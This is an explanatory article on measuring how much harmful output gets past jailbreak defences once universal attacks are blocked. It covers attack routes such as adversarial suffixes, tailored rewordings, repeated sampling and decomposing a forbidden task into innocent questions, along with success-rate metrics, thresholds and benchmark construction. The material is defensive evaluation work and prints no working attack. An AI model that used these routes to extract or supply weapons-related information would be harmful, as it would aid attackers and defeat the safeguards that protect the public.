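# Measuring the harmful output that remains after a jailbreak defence blocks universal attacks

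## Why stopping universal attacks does not stop every harmful answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems or do other serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, or defences, which are anything that stops a model from giving harmful answers. Examples include training the model to refuse, filters that check incoming messages and outgoing answers, and monitoring of the accounts that send the messages. A jailbreak, or attack, is a way of presenting a request to try to get past a safeguard.

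Jailbreaks take many forms. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions very long prompts and unusual writing styles. Another form is the adversarial suffix, a string of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that an attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single suffix, found by automatic search, could make models comply with a wide range of harmful requests.

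Anyone who tests a safeguard has to distinguish requests from queries. A request is one harmful thing that an attacker wants to know or have done, however the attacker words it. A query is one message sent to the system. A single request can take many queries. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions related to chemical weapons, each of which was one request. According to Anthropic, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system.

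Researchers have no standard terms for a request and for each finished wording of an attack that makes it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls the request an "attacker goal" and the wording a "variant". Other researchers use "query" for both, sometimes in the same paper, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows which one it counts.

### Two meanings of "universal"

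Zou and colleagues use "universal" to describe a string, a suffix that stays the same while the request in front of it changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, uses the word for a strategy. This is a way of prompting that dependably gets past the safeguards for "the vast majority of queries" (requests) in one domain, meaning a field of harm such as chemical weapons, and draws out harmful information in great detail. Studies set different thresholds for "the vast majority".

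The second meaning is wider because the text of the attack can change from one request to the next as long as the method stays the same. A strategy may be a role-play that runs over several messages, or a program that rewrites each request. A suffix that draws detailed answers across a whole domain is only one such strategy, so a defence that recognises or disrupts suffixes could stop every universal attack in the first sense but fail to stop most of those in the second.

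The second meaning also sets a higher standard for the answer. The suffix search looked for a suffix that would make the model agree instead of refusing. Sharma and colleagues require the answer to be detailed and reliable, so a vague paragraph from a model that has agreed to help does not meet their definition.

Other groups use the word "universal" in much the same way. The research nonprofit FAR.AI likens a universal jailbreak to "a reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies contrasts it with a one-off case where a model happens to say something toxic. Developers try to stop universal attacks first because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need help with most of them.

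### What the absence of a universal attack leaves open

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a bakery runs a customer chatbot and wants to keep its rye loaf recipe secret. The recipe is the forbidden domain, and it covers questions such as how much water goes into the dough, how long the dough rises and how hot the oven must be. A universal jailbreak would be one trick that gets the chatbot to answer nearly all of these questions in full.

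Suppose the bakery's engineers have stopped every universal trick, but one customer knows a trick that works only for the water, another knows one that works only for the oven, and so on for each part of the recipe. Together, the customers can still write out all of it.

Sharma and colleagues offered rewards to outside testers for answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of a helpful-only model, meaning one trained to help but not to refuse. At the same half-detail standard, though, every question was answered in some reports, from four for the hardest to more than thirty for the easiest. These counts probably overstate how much harmful information the testers obtained, because the most successful testers relied largely on innocent-sounding rewordings and on very long answers that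 gained marks through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less helpful than those of the helpful-only model.

In the public challenge of February 2025, four participants got past all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that a second was a borderline case, because the attack needed substantial changes for some of the questions. The other two obtained detailed answers to all eight without meeting the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. If only those two had succeeded, Anthropic could truthfully have announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though two people had detailed answers to every question.

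A single attack can draw harmful answers to most of the questions in a domain without being universal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor to the same safeguard and found no attack that drew answers to all eight of their questions in detail comparable to that of an unprotected model. They also counted attacks that drew answers to at least six of the eight with at least half that detail, and found one against the final system. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports this attack in the same passage as the absence of a universal jailbreak. A reader told only that there was no universal jailbreak would not know about it.

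Counting universal attacks is not enough to measure how much harm still gets through a defence that blocks them, because an attacker can get a harmful answer in at least four ways that need no universal attack.

### Four routes for a harmful answer

The simplest way to get a harmful answer is to ask for it directly. A customer asks the bakery's chatbot how much water goes into the dough, and the chatbot tells her. A defence built to detect attacks would not catch this request, because it contains no attack.

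Current models seldom fail in this way, but they still do sometimes. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* of August 2025 reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of clearly violating single messages on a wide range of topics, so about one in eighty did not get a harmless response. In July 2026, Anthropic again reported high rates of harmless responses to such requests for Claude Opus 5.

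The amount of harmful output that remains varies by subject. Timm and colleagues gave several leading models technically specific requests about chemical weapons and explosives without using a jailbreak, and every model declined almost all of them. An average across a developer's whole usage policy may therefore overstate how often models answer plain harmful requests in the most dangerous domains and understate it elsewhere. Testers need the rate for the domain they are testing, if only to avoid crediting an attack with an answer that the model would have given anyway.

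A model that refuses a plain request may still answer under an attack tailored to that one request. The chatbot will not tell the customer how much water the recipe takes, but it helps when she writes that her rye dough is too dry and asks how wet it should be. The same wording does not reveal anything about the oven or the rising time. It works because an innocent question about dough is closely related to this secret, and she would need another question to get at a different secret.

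Some harmful requests can be reworded as innocent questions whose answers still help an attacker. FAR.AI created its dataset *ClearHarm* in response to this problem. It took a request from an existing test, about automating abuse on social media, and deleted one word. This left an ordinary programming question, which ChatGPT answered in detail, and the answer would still have served the abuser. Timm and colleagues tried to exclude such cases from their own technical test set by asking experts whether each request could be made to sound benign without changing its substance. This makes scoring cleaner, but a good result on such a set gives little information about requests that can be reworded this way, which real attackers are free to use.

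An attacker can also switch attacks between requests. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues pooled all of each tester's reports, but this made little difference. When they required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no tester got answers to more than five of the ten questions in a single report, or more than six across all their reports. Pooling by person probably understates the danger, because attackers can work together. Timm and colleagues found much of the material for their own attacks in forums, chat servers and code repositories where people trade jailbreak methods.

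A user can also get a harmful answer by repeating a query, because language models choose their words partly by chance and may answer a question they refused a minute earlier. If the customer sends her question about the water a hundred times, the chatbot might refuse ninety-nine times and still give her the answer she needs once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with real jailbreaks, a query that a model refuses on most tries can sometimes produce useful instructions if repeated often enough. An attack that succeeds this rarely doesn't count as a universal jailbreak, which must work reliably, and a test that sends each query once will usually miss it. Rare answers are more likely to appear in deployment than in testing because, as the paper points out, test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models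 process billions a day.

Two things limit this route. First, the attacker has to recognise the right answer. A customer who has never baked can recognise a refusal but cannot tell whether a figure is correct, and Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts typically cannot check scientific claims themselves. Second, repeated attempts are conspicuous. Anthropic notes that outside a contest it could look for users who repeatedly trigger its filters and investigate them, though this helps much less when the attempts are spread over many accounts than when they come from one persistent person.

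On the last route, the attacker never asks the forbidden question. The customer asks how much the finished loaf weighs, how much flour is in it and how much weight a loaf loses in the oven. The chatbot gives these facts to anyone who asks. She adds the lost weight to the weight of the loaf and subtracts the weight of the flour, which gives her the approximate amount of water. She has now worked out the recipe from answers that were each harmless.

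*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of attack on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. An attacker language model asked a larger model a series of innocent-looking questions and combined the replies. A filter checked both the questions and the replies.

Glukhov and colleagues compared the attacking model's confidence in the correct option before and after the exchange. The usual measure, whether any single reply was harmful, would have found little. By their measure, the combined answers revealed more than an established jailbreak method did in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. This shows that an attacker can learn something forbidden from replies that a grader would pass individually. It does not show that a novice could assemble a weapon this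 way, because picking the right option from a list is much easier than carrying out a procedure.

Filters have the same limitation as graders. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes that a safeguard that checks each message in isolation cannot tell one piece of a split task from ordinary use.

An attacker can combine methods. If they split a harmful task into smaller questions, most may pass as ordinary, and rewording or repeating the one that is blocked may get it answered. A test that tries each method separately can therefore miss harmful answers that only a combination would produce.

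## Which numbers to report

In the bakery example, no customer had a trick that worked on the whole recipe, but together they could write out all of it. A tester can spot this pattern only by recording which attack got an answer to which request. The natural record is a table with a row for each attack and a column for each request. Each cell holds a score for how fully the model answered, from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for an answer with all the harmful detail the grader looks for.

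Most measures treat each result as either a success or a failure, so the tester also chooses a cut-off, say 0.5, and counts every cell at or above it as a success. Suppose there are m attacks and n requests, and let yₐᵣ be 1 if attack a succeeds on request r and 0 if it fails. The tester can then calculate four measures from the table.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR (attack success rate) | (1/mn) Σₐ Σᵣ yₐᵣ | Share of all cells that are successes |
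| Best-single-attack coverage | maxₐ [(1/n) Σᵣ yₐᵣ] | Share of requests answered under the most successful attack |
| Any-attack coverage | (1/n) Σᵣ [maxₐ yₐᵣ] | Share of requests answered under at least one attack |
| Success rate of request r | (1/m) Σₐ yₐᵣ | Share of attacks that work on that request |

Best-single-attack coverage is the largest row average, while any-attack coverage is the average of the largest values from each column. Any-attack coverage is therefore never lower than best-single-attack coverage, which is never lower than the mean.

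Plain requests, sent with no attack, belong in a separate row and not in these averages. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models and reported a mean success rate of 26.8% under one of their graders. Counting the plain requests as a ninth attack lowered the mean to 24.7%.

### Why the better defence depends on the measure

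Suppose a tester tries five attacks on ten requests against each of two defences. Under defence A, each attack gets the model to answer two requests, and no two attacks work on the same request.

| Defence A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
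| Attack 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under defence B, one attack answers eight requests and the others answer none.

| Defence B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks 2 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

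| Measure | Defence A | Defence B | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | 20% | 16% | B |
| Best-single-attack coverage | 20% | 80% | A |
| Any-attack coverage | 100% | 80% | B |

A developer who tracks only universal attacks would choose A, even though no request is more exposed under B. Every request has a success rate of 20% under A, while under B eight requests have that rate and two have zero. Developers therefore cannot use success rates for individual requests to detect a universal attack, or a count of universal attacks to tell how many requests still get answers.

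Which defence is better depends on the attacker. Someone who has copied one jailbreak from a forum gets at most two answers under A and may get eight under B. Someone who has all five attacks can get all ten answers under A, but must find out which attack works on which request. If an attack either always or never works on a given request, trying them in random order takes three queries per request on average, or about 30 queries for ten answers, and account monitoring could notice the 20 failures. Under B, the same person needs only eight queries for eight answers once they know which attack works, but can't get the other two answers. B therefore stops a plan that depends on either of those two, while A does not.

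If the developer of defence B blocks attack 1, none of the remaining attacks gets an answer. Defence A has no universal attack to block, so its any-attack coverage stays at 100%. A tester who wants to know what survives a defence against universal attacks should therefore also calculate any-attack coverage with universal attacks excluded.

Real attacks can combine the two patterns. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests two families of attack on small open models, using 100 requests from a public test set. One family encodes the request, and the other has a second model rewrite it repeatedly. The attacker can vary the settings within each family, and each row of the table is one combination of settings.

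| Attack family and model | Combinations tried | Mean ASR | Best single combination | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of the encoding attack worked on only 17 requests, so the attack looks weak by the usual standard. Attackers who tried all 36 versions would have got answers to 43 requests. The gap between the two coverage measures can therefore be large even within one family of attacks. These figures do not carry over to commercial systems, which Maple and colleagues did not test and which often have filters as well as safety training.

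The Llama results also show how easily a tester can change the mean. Of the 36 combinations, 24 failed on every request. Leaving them out would triple the mean to about 8% without changing either coverage measure, so a mean is useful only with a list of the attacks it includes. Any-attack coverage can rise but not fall as the tester adds attacks, so 100% from 36 attacks is not directly comparable with 80% from five. Each extra answer also gives the grader another chance to count a harmless answer as harmful.

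Best-single-attack coverage is enough to represent what an attacker can do only if the attacker has to choose one attack and keep to it. In answering the objection that this number is sufficient, Maple and colleagues accept that it correctly describes the strongest single attack, but point out that other attacks may work on different requests.

### Where to draw the line for "universal"

Researchers who count universal attacks have to decide how many requests an attack must get answered to qualify. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of their eight requests, where an answer counts if it scores at least half as much as a helpful-only model's. In their results, they call an attack "universal" only if it gets all eight answered at that standard, but in a footnote they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority"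 of requests in a domain.

Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it gets answers to at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, or 75%. The other group's threshold of more than five of eight requests means at least six, which is also 75%. The two groups therefore use the same threshold but give different names to what meets it.

| Requests answered | A majority | More than five of eight | At least 75% | All |
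|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 of 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 of 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of serious attacks a test finds depends on the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in an older version of Anthropic's safeguard, but only four produced answers to all eight requests. Timm and colleagues give their threshold as "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another, and an attack that gets answers to exactly 54 requests (75%) meets only the second.

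The cut-off score for a single answer matters just as much. Suppose the successful attack on defence B scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on the ten requests. With a cut-off of 0.5, eight answers count as successes and the attack is universal by the 75% rule. For the same answers, only six count with a cut-off of 0.6 and three with a cut-off of 0.75, so the attack is not universal in either case.

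"Half" can also mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues require half the score of a helpful-only model, while Timm and colleagues require half of the harmful details on their list, along with high marks for compliance and relevance. If a helpful-only model gave 80% of the listed details, an answer with 45% of them would meet the first requirement but not the second.

The choice of threshold does not always change the conclusion. When Timm and colleagues varied theirs from 60% to 90%, the models kept the same ranking by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. This supports their comparison, in which two models had many universal jailbreaks and two had none, but the ranking of models with more similar results could depend on the threshold.

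A threshold can also limit what a tester measures. To save money, Timm and colleagues first ran all 1,500 of their attacks on eight requests per domain and dropped any attack that failed on more than half of them. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, and ran those that still succeeded at least half the time on the full 72. This works well for finding universal attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first screen, but it is a poor way to measure what else gets through, because an attack that works on a quarter of requests will usually be dropped after eight. However, the first stage ran every attack on the same requests, so a tester could calculate any-attack coverage from its complete results.

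The best way to avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold is to report how many attacks got the model to answer at least one request, at least two, and so on up to all of them. Readers can then apply their own definition of "universal".

### When two success rates can be compared

Developers often compare two attack success rates (ASRs) to show that a defence works or that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often does not support such conclusions. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how patients in general would fare. A comparison is valid only if the two underlying quantities are comparable and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately. If a trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival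 on an old one, enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid.

Jailbreak studies make this kind of mistake when they give one attack a single try and another many. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison on a version of Llama 2, an open model, in which a suffix search scored 31% and a rival method scored 89%. The rival method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. But the suffix search got one answer per request, while the rival method got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then chose the most promising one for grading. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give the suffix search 392 tries, using suffixes from earlier in its search.

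They also ran their own experiment, collecting 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20%, except under the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as the settings became more random. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the chance from practically zero to a small one, and small chances add up over 49 attempts. Anyone who saw only the best-of-49 figures might wrongly conclude that these settings made a typical single answer more dangerous.

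An elaborate attack can look effective for the same reason. Another study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss gave 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request, but sent the plain requests only once. On a version of Llama 2, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that made the model's answers very random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little. Some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, so 83% does not measure danger. But most of the other attacks had scored below 60% on this model, so repeating the plain requests may have worked better than those attacks did.

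Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed how many answers each attack could draw per request. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request step by step beat an attack that wraps it in a story by 64% to 32%. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and the story attack could draw one. When each could draw at most five, the story attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They did not repeat the full experiment and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

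Real attackers can try again, so a best-of-many rate may be closer to the real risk than a single-attempt rate. Best-of-many rates are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts.

Researchers sometimes use the same name for different measures. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, one paper uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the best single attack, while another uses it for the share of requests on which at least one attempt works. Defence A would score 20% under the first definition and 100% under the second.

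Luck also inflates best-single-attack coverage when a tester tries many attacks and reports the best one. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks has an even chance of working on any request. On a test of eight requests, about 145 of the attacks would work on six or more and appear to have at least 75% coverage. On a test of 72 requests, almost certainly none would reach 75%. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the best attack on one set of requests and scoring it on another.

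Comparing success rates across domains is harder still, because a higher rate for hacking than for chemical weapons may mean only that the hacking requests were easier to get answered. Comparing the same defence before and after a change is safer, provided that the requests, the number of attempts and the grader's error rates stay the same and the attacker has an equal chance to adapt to both versions.

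### How much a small test can show

A tester who has tried ten requests usually wants to know about all the similar requests that people might make. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The textbook interval for a share p of n requests is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). For eight successes in ten, it runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. For no successes, it shrinks to exactly 0%, which wrongly implies that ten refusals prove the defence perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, advises against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), such as this one, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

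Timm and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval runs from 49% to 94% for eight requests out of ten, and from 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. The any-attack coverage of defences A and B differs by only two requests and the intervals overlap widely, so this test does not establish that B is better on that measure. Although six of eight and 54 of 72 are both 75%, the larger sample is better evidence. By the same formula, six of eight is compatible with true rates from 41% to 93%, and 54 of 72 with rates from 64% to 84%. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wants to confirm that a jailbreak clears the 75% line needs about 103 trials, even if its true rate is 85%.

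Both formulas assume that the observations are independent, but repeated attempts at one request are not. Suppose a tester sends ten requests 100 times each, and the model always answers two of them and never answers the other eight. Treating the 200 successes in 1,000 attempts as independent gives an interval of 18% to 23%. But the repeats added no information, because the first attempt at each request already showed what the model would do. The result is therefore two successes in ten requests, with an interval of 6% to 51%.

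In practice, the outcomes of attempts at the same request are partly correlated. If the correlation is ρ, k attempts give as much information about the overall success rate as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to about two independent ones. The simplest solution is to calculate each request's success rate and treat it as one data point.

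*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error, a common measure of an estimate's uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that two test scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Different requests may be related too. Timm and colleagues wrote 36 technical requests for each domain, six on each of six topics, and a filter that misses one request on a topic may well miss the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests reporting the number of groups of related questions next to the number of questions.

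A report of zero successes needs to include an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent requests all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Requests tried, none answered | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 72 | 4% |
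| 360 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When Timm and colleagues sent their 36 technical requests about chemical weapons without a jailbreak, none of the four models in their main comparison answered any of them. The upper bound on the share of such requests each model would answer is therefore about 8%. They sent each request ten times, but counting all 360 attempts separately would give a bound of 0.8%, which is ten times too low. Even the 8% bound holds only if the 36 requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, and they were not chosen at random. A language model drafted them, and the researchers then selected and revised them with the help of experts. The bound is a guide to other requests written in the same way, but real attackers may ask different ones.

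The same reasoning applies to attacks. None of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5, so at most about 0.3% of the attacks in that pool are likely to be. But Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations in the pool at more than 100 million, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. An expert who assembled 500 further combinations by hand also found no universal attack on that model.

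### A minimum report

Maple and colleagues ask researchers to publish the success rate of every version of an attack, along with the mean rate, the best rate and the any-attack coverage. Nguyen and colleagues add the rule for counting a success, the limits on attempts, evidence that the grader is accurate, and results for plain requests under the same limits as the attacks. A report on a defence that blocks universal attacks also needs the success rate for each request, because the remaining harm may lie in a few of them. Testers can number the requests instead of quoting them, to avoid showing attackers which ones get through.

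The table below fills in such a report for defences A and B, assuming that the tester chose the ten requests at random from one domain and that neither model answered any plain request. The tester tries each plain request five times to match the five attempts made with attacks, one with each attack.

| What to report | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, and how the tester chose them | 10, at random from one domain | 10, the same ones |
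| Attacks, and how the tester chose them | 5, fixed before the test | 5, the same ones |
| Attempts per attack on each request | 1 | 1 |
| Rule for a success | Score of at least 0.5 | Score of at least 0.5 |
| Grader, and its error rates | Same grader for both, checked against human labels | Same grader for both, checked against human labels |
| Baseline compliance, five attempts per request | 0 of 10 (upper bound 26%) | 0 of 10 (upper bound 26%) |
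| Mean ASR | 20% (10 of 50 cells) | 16% (8 of 50 cells) |
| Best-single-attack coverage, with 95% interval | 20% (6% to 51%) | 80% (49% to 94%) |
| Any-attack coverage, with 95% interval | 100% (72% to 100%) | 80% (49% to 94%) |
| Success rate of each request | 20% for all ten | 20% for requests 1 to 8, 0% for 9 and 10 |
| Universal attacks, at a threshold of 75% of requests | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Any-attack coverage without the universal attacks | 100% | 0% |

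## Choosing the harmful requests and measuring what is answered without an attack

The sample report on defences A and B assumed that the tester had drawn ten requests at random from one domain. In practice, nobody has a complete list of harmful requests to draw from. Testers write their own or borrow someone else's, so they measure leakage only for those requests.

The mix of minor and serious requests in a test can by itself change the measured leakage. Suppose a model answers 20% of requests about minor harms and 2% of requests about serious ones. It would answer about 18% of the requests in a test with 90 minor and 10 serious ones, and 11% in a test with 50 of each. A reader could not tell from either overall figure that the rate for serious requests is 2%.

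### Harmful content and stated intent

Some requests are harmful because of what they ask for. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for detailed instructions on making a dangerous microbe harder to treat, however they word the question. Other requests are harmful only because the person states a plan. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun so they can shoot a crowd. Without the plan, this is an ordinary question about how to get a gun.

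A model can refuse the second kind of request because of the plan it contains, without judging whether the information is dangerous. It could therefore score 0% on a test of such requests and still give the same information to anyone who leaves the plan out, as a real attacker probably would. The test would measure whether the model refuses to help people who announce that they mean harm, which is useful to know but a much easier standard to meet.

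Stated intent also makes attack results harder to interpret. If an attack works by hiding that intent, the model may be answering a legitimate question, and a grader may record a successful jailbreak even though the attacker learned nothing forbidden. A tester can check for this by deleting the stated intent and sending the rest as a plain request. If the model answers, and most people would agree that it should, the attack has added little.

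### How FAR.AI built its two sets of requests

Timm and colleagues used two sets of 180 requests, each with 36 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. DeepHarm contains requests for specific technical content that do not state any intent. Propensity contains broader questions whose harmful purpose is obvious.

To build DeepHarm, the researchers divided each domain into six topics and wrote a short description and two example requests for each. They then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model they had jailbroken, write 15 candidate requests per topic, or 450 in all. The same model revised the candidates up to three times to remove filler, statements of intent and any wording that suggested a legitimate use.

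Three other open models rated every candidate for technical sense and focus on misuse, because commercial models often refused to give ratings. The researchers reviewed the candidates on which the three models disagreed and picked six per topic by hand.

Two outside experts then rated each of the 180 requests. They judged whether it made scientific sense and whether it was clearly harmful beyond ordinary dual use (use for both good and bad ends), and they looked for innocent ways to reword it. The researchers revised requests that fell short, using the experts' suggestions.

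Propensity took less work to build. The researchers started from existing requests about chemistry, biology and cyberattacks and kept those whose creators had labelled them maximally unsafe. DeepSeek-V4-Pro selected 40 per domain and wrote similar requests for the other two domains. The researchers used two models to find duplicates and requests that made no technical sense, then replaced those requests. They did not ask experts to rate this set because they thought its harmfulness was easier to see.

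For DeepHarm, Timm and colleagues looked for requests that were clearly misuse, not necessarily the most harmful ones. They reasoned that extreme requests may be easier for safeguards to detect, and that attackers want help with many other things. Each answered request in a DeepHarm leakage figure therefore shows that the model gave technical help with something harmful, but not how serious the harm would be.

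As a final check, Timm and colleagues asked each of the four models in their main comparison to label every request as harmful or safe, and 1,439 of the 1,440 labels were "harmful". This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers counted a blocked or refused attempt as a "harmful" label. Claude Fable 5's filter blocked every plain request in both sets, so it may have blocked the labelling questions too, in which case the model itself labelled nothing. The researchers also report no labels for harmless requests, so a model that called everything harmful would have got a perfect score.

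### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap more with teaching, industry and safety work. In most disputed cases, both experts still gave at least a medium rating for technical sense and misuse, and often one gave a high rating.

Timm and colleagues give three reasons why this should not change their conclusions. The models refused almost all of these requests when asked plainly, and they also labelled them as harmful. The 75% threshold for a universal attack leaves room for a few doubtful requests. A universal attack must also work on the Propensity requests, whose purpose nobody disputes.

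The second and third reasons are good ones when counting universal jailbreaks, but they do not help when measuring how much gets through request by request. Three doubtful requests out of 36 can move a leakage figure by eight percentage points, and a model that answers only those three may be leaking nothing clearly harmful. Testers should therefore keep the experts' ratings next to the results for each request, and calculate the leakage figure both with and without the doubtful requests.

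### What four models answered without an attack

For their baseline test, Timm and colleagues sent each request to each model ten times with no jailbreak, to imitate someone who keeps repeating a question. They counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies passed their automated graders. The table gives the number of DeepHarm requests that each model answered, out of 36 in each domain.

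| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 180 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 180 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 180 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 15 of 180 |

On Propensity, all four models scored 0 of 36 in every domain. Every request that a model answered came from the set that states no intent, as one would expect if refusals depend partly on stated intent. The two sets also differ in how technical they are, so intent may not be the whole explanation.

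Grok 4.5's rate is 8% overall but 19% in the radiological and nuclear domain, with a 95% interval of 10% to 35%. Grading errors probably do not explain the higher rate. The graders passed none of the 7,200 attempts on Propensity, so they rarely if ever mistake a plain refusal for a harmful answer. Grok's safeguards did recognise the requests, since all 36 in that domain count as "harmful" in the labelling check, but a model can classify a request as harmful and still answer it.

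The count does not show how often Grok answered each of the seven requests. A person who asked only once would succeed on about 2% of the domain's requests if Grok answered each of the seven once in ten tries, and on 19% if it answered them every time. Publishing the number of successes out of ten for each request would remove this uncertainty.

A tester needs these counts to interpret any attack on the same model. Suppose a jailbreak got Grok to answer 20 of the 36 radiological and nuclear requests. As many as seven of those answers might have been available without the jailbreak, just by repeating the request, so the jailbreak might have added as few as 13.

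These figures are from July 2026, and newer models have appeared since. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers tests of Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, among others.

A model that rarely answers harmful requests without an attack may still answer them under attack. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three kinds of attack then succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

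### Blocks and refusals

A request can go unanswered because a filter blocks it before the model writes anything, or because the model receives it and declines. The table shows Timm and colleagues' figures for the share of plain DeepHarm attempts that each company's system blocked before the model could respond.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
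| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 81% | 20% | 6% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 81% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

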